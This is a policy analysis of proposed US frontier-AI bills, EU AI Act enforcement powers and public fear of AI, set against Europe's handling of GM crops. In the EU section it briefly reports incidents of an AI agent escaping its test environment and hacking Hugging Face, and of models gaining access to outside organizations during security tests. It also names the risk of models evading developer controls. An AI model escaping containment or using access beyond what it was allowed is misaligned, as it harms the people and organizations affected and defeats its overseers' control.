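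A provisional order expires within 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order. That order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

If the Secretary does nothing, the model returns to the market. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, so a Secretary could keep a model off the market for years, but would have to publish a new justification every 90 days.

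Under this bill, a developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court can overturn an order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but it cannot replace the Secretary's judgement with its own. Until a final order follows, it can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A shutdown as short as the one in June could therefore end before any court examined it, and perhaps before Commerce ruled on the hearing.

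Anthropic's main defence in June was that rival models could find the same software flaws. The FRONTIER Act would make that defence uncertain. It excludes information already available in similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. But it counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help is publicly available when anyone can buy access to a rival model that provides it.

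The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export-control letter for that purpose. A letter based on another ground, such as use by a foreign military, might still be lawful.

Some of the bill's supporters want to strengthen it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, wants the government to be able to press companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes the bill for giving the office that would run the system no money and no power to demand documents. An office that weak would cause long delays in a permission system, but under this bill it would probably issue fewer stop orders instead.

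### The Senate draft

Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, have negotiated a different Senate bill. It would impose a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by Reuters.

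By mid-September, the senators had not published the bill's text or settled how much power the government would have. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce the bill the following week, but press accounts in October still described it as a draft.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were also debating whether the Commerce Secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would put more of the burden of proof on the developer than the House bill does. Its effect on releases would depend on whether the developer had to satisfy the Secretary before release. If so, the Secretary could hold up a model by not responding to the developer's submission. If the Secretary could instead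 ask for proof at any time but had to issue an order to block a model, the developer could release it unless the Secretary acted.

Klobuchar wants any agreement to require that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The negotiators disagree about who should run the tests. A rule that government tests must finish before release would be an approval gate, even if the bill didn't call it one. A shortage of testers, or an unresolved disagreement among them, could then delay a model for months.

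### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, Politico reported on 16 October. The bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The House bill uses the same thresholds but covers more kinds of weapon and some violent crimes. California's law also uses them in its definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces.

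Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to stop a model, and no other department could suspend a model at all. If either Commerce or the judge did not act, the model would stay on the market.

Under the House bill, by contrast, a model can be taken offline before the developer argues its case. That protects the public better if the danger is only hours away. Anthropic's approach, in which the developer argues first, gives developers more protection if Commerce is wrong, as Anthropic believes it was in June.

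Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the threshold is high and that the bill would regulate the company that wrote it. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), says none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. But the draft's test is the risk of harm, so a judge could halt a model before it hurt anyone.

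| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Senate draft, as reported | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | The federal government, details unsettled | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Threshold | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A model judged unsafe | The same figures as the House bill, for fewer kinds of danger |
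| Who must prove what | Commerce must show adequate evidence at a hearing | The developer may have to prove that it takes reasonable steps | Commerce must persuade the judge that the risk is real |
| Who reviews the decision | A Commerce hearing officer, then a federal court | A federal court | The judge, before the model goes offline |
| If nobody acts before release | The model goes out | The model probably goes out | The model goes out |
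| If nobody acts after a stop order | The order expires within 45 or 90 days | No expiry rule reported | No expiry rule reported |

### The bill closest to a permission requirement

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, nobody could release such a model, even as open source, unless its developer complied with the programme's rules for participants. The penalty would be $1 million a day.

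A developer seems to have to take part in the programme before releasing a model, but not to pass a test. If so, a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even after a poor result. The department might still delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, since the developer could not be sure it had complied until the requests stopped. This is the most plausible route to European-style gridlock in any of these texts.

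### State laws and the White House Accord

The laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims (Ziosi et al., *Trust but Verify*, 2026). A model stays on sale even if state officials never read its disclosure.

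Disclosure could still make it easier to introduce a stricter system. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety tests before they allow its release, and California's law will produce some of the evidence they would need.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). It resembles an audit law, but a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty. Two weeks earlier, a coalition of safety and consumer groups wrote to the Senate that voluntary commitments were not enough and asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

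### Could a state create its own gate?

The House bill as introduced would override state rules on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. The bill would also go further than those laws by barring states from making a developer obtain "approval as a condition of" releasing a model where the requirement concerns catastrophic risk, so no state could set up an approval gate of that kind.

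On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. If a permission requirement counts as stricter protection under the final wording, a single state could impose one. European governments similarly acted alone in 1997 when they banned approved GM crops.

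Technology companies want one national rule instead. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads an industry trade group, argued for a "harmonized national approach" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The EU's common rules for GM crops give member states a vote on individual products, but none of the American bills would give US states such a vote.

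The Trump administration has opposed even a disclosure law. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back next session.

### Congress after the November elections

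Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January, after an election in which many voters cited AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Democrats are arguing over a special committee on AI, which some incoming committee leaders oppose to protect their own authority. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint AI committee. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

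Trahan's rewrite is the most concrete change to a bill. Besides protecting stricter state laws, it would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes would require developers to seek permission. Obernolte had not agreed to them, and Trahan may go ahead without him. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

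The Senate draft will also face new leadership in January, when Thune will no longer lead the majority and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in frontier safety bills but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

The new majorities cannot pass a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. As of October, his administration had rejected calls for more oversight, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

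While Congress is deadlocked, developers can continue releasing frontier models without federal permission, but the Commerce Department keeps the export-control power it used in June.

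## Could EU member states block an AI model as they block GM crops?

EU member states cannot block an AI model this way under current EU law. A frontier model needs no permission before it goes on sale in the EU, so governments have no application to vote on. Only the European Commission can order a model off the EU market, and it can do so, or refuse to, even if most governments disagree. Governments can still restrict some products built on a model, and national data protection authorities can stop a company from processing people's data. In July 2026 the EU narrowed governments' power over products by giving the Commission sole supervision of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

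### Before a model goes on sale

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. ChatGPT is a system, meaning a product that people use, and it runs on a model that OpenAI trained. The Commission supervises all general-purpose models but shares supervision of systems with national authorities.

The strictest rules for models apply to what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

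The notification determines which duties apply to the model. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects that argument, the stricter duties apply. The developer may still sell the model, even if the Commission rejects the argument or never replies.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documents for regulators. Developers in the stricter category must test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before selling there. None of these duties requires a developer to get an official's approval, although the Commission can penalize a developer that neglects them.

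The Act does contain an approval gate for a few systems, though governments will not vote on the results. Some biometric systems, such as certain kinds of face recognition, will need an outside assessment before sale once the rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027. If one company built both the system and its underlying model, the AI Office will be responsible for the assessment and must delegate it to an independent testing body.

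### What the Commission can do about a model

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It does so through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not a separate agency like EFSA. Its main powers are in four articles:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it suspects a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and hire outside experts.
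- Article 93 lets it require a developer to follow the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a measure under Article 93 is one ground for a fine.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can order a model withdrawn without such a finding, as long as withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate". The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic reportedly had in June, and it can challenge the decision in the EU courts.

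Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction, unlike the House bill in the United States. If the Commission had a model withdrawn, the model would stay off the European market until the Commission reversed its decision or a court overturned it. The law would then work much like an approval gate for that model, though without a vote by governments.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 of the AI Act contains no such provision, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development. Even if the Commission did examine an unreleased model, the Act would not require the developer to wait for the result.

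### The first four months of enforcement

The duties for developers of new models took effect in August 2025, but the article on fines applied only from 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

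Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The safety requests followed two incidents in the summer of 2026, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organizations during security tests. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient.

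Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, and its text supports both sides. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers in the stricter category to reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If Article 2 prevails, the Commission will have little power over a model until its release.

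In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which draws on a report by Heise. The Commission pointed out that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It is also building secure test environments to examine models itself. No reports of a formal evaluation, a withdrawal or a fine under these rules had appeared by early December, so the Commission seems to have used only its mildest powers so far.

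### What governments vote on

The AI Act also has a committee of national representatives, which under Article 98 uses the same voting procedure as the committees on GM crops. It votes on general rules, such as how the Commission carries out evaluations and conducts cases that could end in a fine, but never on whether a particular model may be sold.

Until July 2026 the committee's tasks also included approving codes of practice, which are voluntary guides to how developers can meet their duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed the committee's vote on the codes because they have limited legal effect. The Commission now considers the opinion of the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, and then judges whether a code is adequate.

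Governments have one other related vote. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may draft binding rules to replace it, and governments vote on the draft in the committee. If neither side reaches a qualified majority, the replacement rules might be delayed, but developers would still have to follow the Act and could keep selling their models.

Governments, acting through the Council, can also stop the Commission from changing certain technical details, such as the 10²⁵ threshold, by objecting within three months. The European Parliament can do the same. A lower threshold would give more developers extra duties, but it would not require any of them to seek permission.

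Governments can influence individual cases through the AI Board, but only as advisers. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model and can go ahead even if most members disagree.

The Commission has appointed a separate scientific panel of 60 independent experts, with the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the stricter category. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to.

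Unlike EFSA with GM crops, the panel has no duty to assess each model, so a model can go on sale without an official scientific opinion. In that case, governments have no favourable opinion to disregard, but political decisions are also harder to detect. If the Commission withdrew a model that the panel had never assessed, outsiders would have no independent finding to compare with the decision.

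### What the 2026 amendments moved to the AI Office

Governments have their most direct influence through national authorities, which supervise many AI systems under the Act. Before the amendments, the AI Office could supervise a system if the same company had built both the system and its underlying model, but the Act did not explicitly exclude national authorities. Since August 2026, the AI Office has had exclusive power over most such systems, including those whose model comes from another company in the same group. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

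National authorities keep several areas:

- systems that a company builds on another company's model, such as recruitment software that runs on Claude
- AI in regulated products such as medical devices
- AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids
- many uses by police, border agencies, banks and courts

A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office's control can ask the office to act. It must describe the facts and the rules it thinks the company broke. The AI Office has four months to say it will act or explain why it won't. Before banning a system in a country, the office must notify that country's authority, but it doesn't need the authority's consent.

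Many national authorities were not ready to use even the powers they kept. The Act's rules on setting them up had applied since August 2025. In the amending regulation of July 2026, EU lawmakers cited delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The regulation does not give the number of countries that were late. The postponed rules will apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

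### The safeguard clauses for AI and GM crops

EU product laws often contain a safeguard clause, which lets one country restrict a dangerous product before the others agree. Governments used such a clause to ban GM crops that the EU had approved, and the AI Act has one for AI systems.

Article 79 covers systems that pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If a national authority finds that such a system breaks the rules, it orders the company to fix or withdraw the system in no more than 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban the system from the national market and must tell the Commission and the other member states.

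Other national authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. If none of them does, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too. If one does, Article 81 gives the Commission six months after being notified of the ban to decide whether it can stand. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the deadlines are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision.

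A clause in the EU's 2001 directive on GMOs let a government provisionally ban an approved crop if new information gave it detailed grounds to suspect a risk. The Commission had to put a proposal to the other governments before it could lift the ban. Governments could not agree on whether to approve GM crops, but in June 2005 and March 2009 their ministers rejected such proposals by a qualified majority, which let individual countries keep their bans.

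Member states cannot protect one another in this way under the AI Act, because the Commission decides without a vote. However, a ban on an AI system can extend across the EU if nobody objects in time, whereas a GM ban under the safeguard clause applied only in the country that imposed it. A single objection is enough to send an AI ban to the Commission, so bans would probably spread this way only for products with few defenders.

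The Act has no rule for what happens if the Commission misses its six-month deadline. The national ban would presumably remain until the Commission decided, and the Commission has often delayed decisions on applications to grow GM crops.

National authorities currently have few rules on which to base a ban, because the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They can act against prohibited practices and against failures to tell people, as required, that they are dealing with AI. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibitions have covered systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, if the developer intended this or failed to take reasonable precautions against it.

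Even this rule leaves national authorities with limited power, as the case of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, shows. Manipulated sexual images made with Grok appeared on X, and the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A case under the new prohibition would also be handled at EU level, by the AI Office, because Grok is part of a very large platform.

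### Data protection, labour law and national security

The AI Act leaves data protection law in place. A national data protection authority can order a company to stop processing personal data, which can take a chatbot offline, as happened to ChatGPT in Italy in 2023.

OpenAI had no EU headquarters then, so the Italian authority could act alone. A company whose main EU office is in Ireland answers chiefly to the Irish authority. Another country's authority can take urgent measures on its own territory, but for at most three months. To go further, it needs either action by the Irish authority or a binding decision from the European Data Protection Board, in which all the national authorities vote.

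Among these procedures, the Board's vote most resembles the one on GM crops, because national representatives can decide a case about a single company. But the Board's members come from independent regulators, not governments. The procedure also prevents a lasting deadlock, because the Board decides by simple majority if it cannot reach a two-thirds majority in an ordinary dispute, and the chair breaks ties. The Board can rule only on breaches of data protection law, so fear that a model is dangerous would not be sufficient grounds.

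Governments also keep their powers over national security. A government can forbid its ministries and army from using a model. It could try to justify a wider ban on the same grounds, but the EU courts could examine whether the ban was necessary. Countries may also pass laws that protect workers from the way employers use AI.

### If Austria wanted a model off its market

Suppose that in early 2027 Austria, which has consistently voted against GM crops, wants to remove a new American model from its market. The developer has its main EU office in Dublin and sells access through its own chatbot. An Austrian company uses the model in software that ranks job applicants.

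| What Austria wants | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop its ministries from using the model | Austria | Affects only the government's own use |
| Restrict how employers use the model | Austria, by law | The law must protect workers |
| Ban the recruitment software | Austria's authority, then the Commission if anyone objects | The high-risk rules apply only from December 2027 |
| Stop the chatbot from processing Austrians' data | Austria's data protection authority, for up to three months | Needs an urgent data protection problem |
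| Ban the chatbot under the AI Act | The AI Office | Austria can ask and gets an answer within four months |
| Withdraw the model | The Commission | Austria can ask, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer |

Austria could take the first four steps and still not remove the model. Austrian ministries would stop using it, and the recruitment company might lose a product. But other Austrian companies could still build on the model, and the public could use the chatbot again once the data protection order expired.

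Austria would not get a vote even if other countries supported it, and the Commission could leave the model on sale even if all 27 governments wanted it withdrawn. Austria could sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would probably struggle to win, because under Article 93 the Commission "may" demand a withdrawal but does not have to.

### Pressure on the Commission

Austria's best chance would be to persuade the Commission to act against the chatbot. National governments nominate the Commission's members, and it needs their support on budgets and other laws, so it would find it hard to ignore a majority of them. It would also have to give its reasons if it refused a request to act.

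The AI Act gives the Commission room to respond to political concerns because it defines systemic risk to include foreseeable harm to "society as a whole", as well as to health, safety and fundamental rights. A government could argue that a model's effect on employment or elections meets that definition, but the harm must come from the model's advanced capabilities and be able to spread widely. No court has yet ruled on how broadly to interpret "society as a whole".

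A decision based mainly on politics might not survive in court, particularly if the scientific panel had advised against it. But *Commission's GM Review and Reform Proposal* points out that the Pfizer ruling, on which the Commission bases its deference to EFSA, upheld a decision that departed from scientific advice because the values at stake were so high. The Commission could use that argument to defend restrictions on a model it thought might cause a catastrophe.

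Campaigners have fewer formal ways to influence decisions on AI models than on GM crops. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, and insiders can report problems anonymously. A campaign group would have to lobby the Commission or find a breach of the AI Act in a system the tool does cover.

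The Commission also faces pressure not to act. The leading AI developers are American, and its relations with them were already tense when enforcement began. It has still penalized American technology companies, including Google, which it fined €890 million in July 2026 under a competition law for large digital platforms, etailment reports.

### Changing the law

An approval gate for models would need a new law or an amendment to the AI Act. The Commission would have to propose it, and both the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments would have to agree. Countries that wanted to keep models on the market could block the proposal by denying it a qualified majority, as opponents of GM crops do to prevent an approval.

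The EU can amend the Act quickly when governments agree. The 2026 changes took just over eight months, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to their entry into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The opt-out for growing GM crops took five years. But the 2026 changes delayed rules and moved power to the Commission, whereas an approval gate would add a major new restriction.

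If the EU did create an approval gate, the risk of gridlock would depend on who had to approve each model. The law could let the Commission decide alone, as it does now when it restricts a model. If the law instead sent every model to the Article 98 committee, abstentions would count against approval, and the gridlock over GM crops could be repeated with AI. Governments might demand a committee vote, or a right to ban approved models at home, in exchange for supporting the law.

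## Do people fear AI as Europeans came to fear GM food?

Many people fear AI, and in the United States it was an issue in the November 2026 elections. This fear has some of the same causes as the fear of GM food, because both technologies are new, hard to understand and controlled by distant companies. But Europeans who disliked GM food mostly wanted to avoid eating it, whereas people who worry about AI want many different things, only some of which concern whether a company may release a model.

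### What makes a risk frightening

In the late 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, to learn why the public and experts disagreed about danger. In one comparison of 30 hazards, college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings mostly followed annual deaths. The students' rankings also reflected other characteristics of the hazards. Slovic explained in a 1987 article in *Science* that most of these characteristics fall into two groups.

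Slovic called the first group dread. People dread a hazard if they can't control it, if it could kill many people at once, or if some people bear the risk while others get the benefit. The second group makes a hazard unfamiliar, which happens if it is new or invisible, if its harm is delayed, or if scientists don't understand it well. Dread has more influence on politics, because the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. His map of 81 hazards placed DNA technology among the least familiar, about a decade before GM food reached European shops.

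Both technologies have many of these characteristics:

| Characteristic | GM food in the late 1990s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of control | Shoppers could not avoid it without a label | People can refuse to use a chatbot, but not an employer's decision to use AI |
| Invisibility | Nobody can see or taste an altered gene | People often can't tell whether a text or image is real |
| Novelty | The first crops arrived in Europe in 1996 | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |
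| Possible catastrophe | Modified genes spreading permanently to other plants | AI-made weapons, or systems that escape human control |
| Unequal benefits | Seed companies and farmers gained, while consumers saw little benefit | Developers profit, while workers fear for their jobs and households for their electricity bills |

The main difference is that GM food enters the body. It also seemed to interfere with nature, and together these made "Frankenfood" an effective insult. AI looks more like the latest in a long line of machines, and people are more likely to fear that it will replace them, deceive them or stop obeying them.

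Early on, Americans worried more about ordinary harms from AI than about catastrophe. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Each person rated five problems, drawn at random from a list of 13, on how likely they were to affect many people within ten years and how important they were to manage. Privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and digital manipulation ranked highest. A failure of critical AI systems that killed at least a tenth of humanity ranked lower, even below AI acting against its users' values. Zhang and Dafoe think people gave the catastrophe less weight because they considered it unlikely.

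By 2023, around 45% of Americans thought AI could cause human extinction. But they considered nuclear weapons, world war, climate change and pandemics more dangerous, and placed AI only slightly above asteroids.

### Whom people trust

Most people can't test GM maize or a frontier model themselves, so they have to rely on someone else's word. Zhang and Dafoe reviewed earlier research and found that distrust of the companies and regulators responsible for GM food is a compelling explanation for opposition to it. People who trusted scientists and regulators accepted GM food more readily, while those who distrusted the food industry and trusted environmental watchdogs tended to oppose it.

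In 2018, only 41% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI, and only 26% had that much in the federal government. But trust in these institutions did not predict support for developing AI in Zhang and Dafoe's data, whereas trust in institutions did predict support for GM food.

In a nationally representative American survey from 2023, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) did find that people who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less likely to support restrictions. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning advanced systems. The earlier survey asked about different policies, and ChatGPT came out between the two, so they don't necessarily conflict.

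Bullock and colleagues also found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to favour slowing AI and banning some of it. This complicates the comparison with GM food, because distrust of official safety assurances made Europeans more hostile to it. Someone who distrusts both AI companies and the government may fear new models and still not want a government department to decide which ones can be released.

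### Opinion before and after ChatGPT

According to Slovic, people should fear a hazard less as it becomes more familiar. A Swiss study suggests the opposite happened with AI, at least at first. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and of 1,488 people in July and August 2023, after it did. Both samples matched the Swiss adult population on age, gender and language region.

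The survey described seven situations in which AI might help make a decision. Respondents said how acceptable AI was in each and how much control people should keep. The options for control ranged from a human deciding alone to AI deciding alone, with two forms of shared control in between.

Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations. The share of people who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans to decide alone rose from 18% to 26%. Gaps in acceptance by gender, education and language region widened.

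The study can't prove that ChatGPT caused the change, because other things happened during those 17 months, including a steep rise in the share of Swiss news stories that mentioned AI. European opinion had moved in the same direction when GM food became news, but much further in countries such as France and Greece. The GM surveys measured opposition to a product, whereas the Swiss one measured acceptance of particular uses, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

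About three-quarters of the Swiss respondents in 2023 still accepted some role for AI in decisions. They had become more insistent on human control, which a government can require without stopping anyone from releasing a model.

### Concern and support for regulation

Americans have become more negative about AI since then. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, more than 70% said AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. In other YouGov polls, the share with negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 told Gallup they felt hopeful about AI. Young people had been the least worried group in 2018, when 40% of Americans under 38 rated each of the problems in Zhang and Dafoe's survey very important, compared with 85% of those over 73.

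More specific worries have grown too. In September 2026, 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year, according to Gallup (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). Concern about AI's effect on the environment also rose over the year, according to an AP-NORC poll (PBS News, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026).

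Such concern does not necessarily mean support for a particular law. In 2018, 82% of Americans agreed that AI or robots should be carefully managed, and Zhang and Dafoe noted that a 2017 Eurobarometer survey found similar levels of agreement in the EU. Someone who agrees with that statement could want an approval gate, a yearly audit or just a published safety plan. In 2023, more than half of Americans said they supported a more demanding policy, a pause on some kinds of AI development, and their support stayed fairly steady when pollsters changed the wording. But a pause differs from an approval gate because it applies to every developer at once and doesn't require a decision on each model.

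European opinion may be milder. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, about 62% of people in the EU viewed robots and AI at work positively, while 84% said these technologies needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency at work. That survey is older than the American polls and covers only the workplace, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Worldwide, the share of people who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford data that Axios cites.

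European opinion matters most for the comparison with GM crops, because EU governments blocked those crops partly in response to their voters. A government is unlikely to delay AI models to please voters who want careful management but generally like the technology. But most Europeans had no strong view of GM food in the early 1990s either.

### How much AI weighs with voters

People can worry about something without letting it affect their vote. In 2023, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. The same was true of Medicare and Social Security, the American public programmes for health care and pensions in old age, yet politicians still rarely dare to cut either. Politicians can learn little from a question about the single most important issue about those that voters rank second or third.

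In the 2026 congressional elections, the answer depended heavily on how pollsters asked the question. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% of voters named AI data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, as the most important issue facing the country. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report on an exit poll in which NBC asked people who had just voted how much the issue had counted. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports CNN's figures for voters' top concern.

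| What voters were asked | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue facing the country (NBC poll) | October 2026 | 3% named AI data centres |
| Top concern (CNN exit poll) | November 2026 | Economy 39%, democracy 32%, immigration 14%, health care 8%, foreign policy 4%, crime 3% |
| How much data centres counted in the vote for Congress (NBC exit poll) | November 2026 | "Crucial" for 23%, a "major" factor for another 33% |

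The six answers in CNN's poll add up to 100%, so voters probably chose from a fixed list without AI on it. In that case, the poll could not have shown that AI was anyone's top concern.

The NBC exit poll has the opposite problem because it named the issue and asked voters to rate it, and a voter could call several issues major without choosing between them. The 56% who called it crucial or major may also include people who welcomed data centres. Even voters who had opposed them for months might have supported the same candidate if the issue had never come up. The poll shows that most voters said the issue mattered to them when reminded of it, but not how many votes it changed.

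Reports also differ on what the question was about. Nazzaro and Frazin say data centres, Reason says AI data centres, and Lau and colleagues and The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* say AI and data centres. The difference matters because someone may object to a data centre that raises local electricity prices and have no opinion on frontier models.

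CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a link between voters' views of data centres and their views of AI. Large majorities opposed a new data centre in their own community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed data centres, but those who did still voted mainly for their own party.

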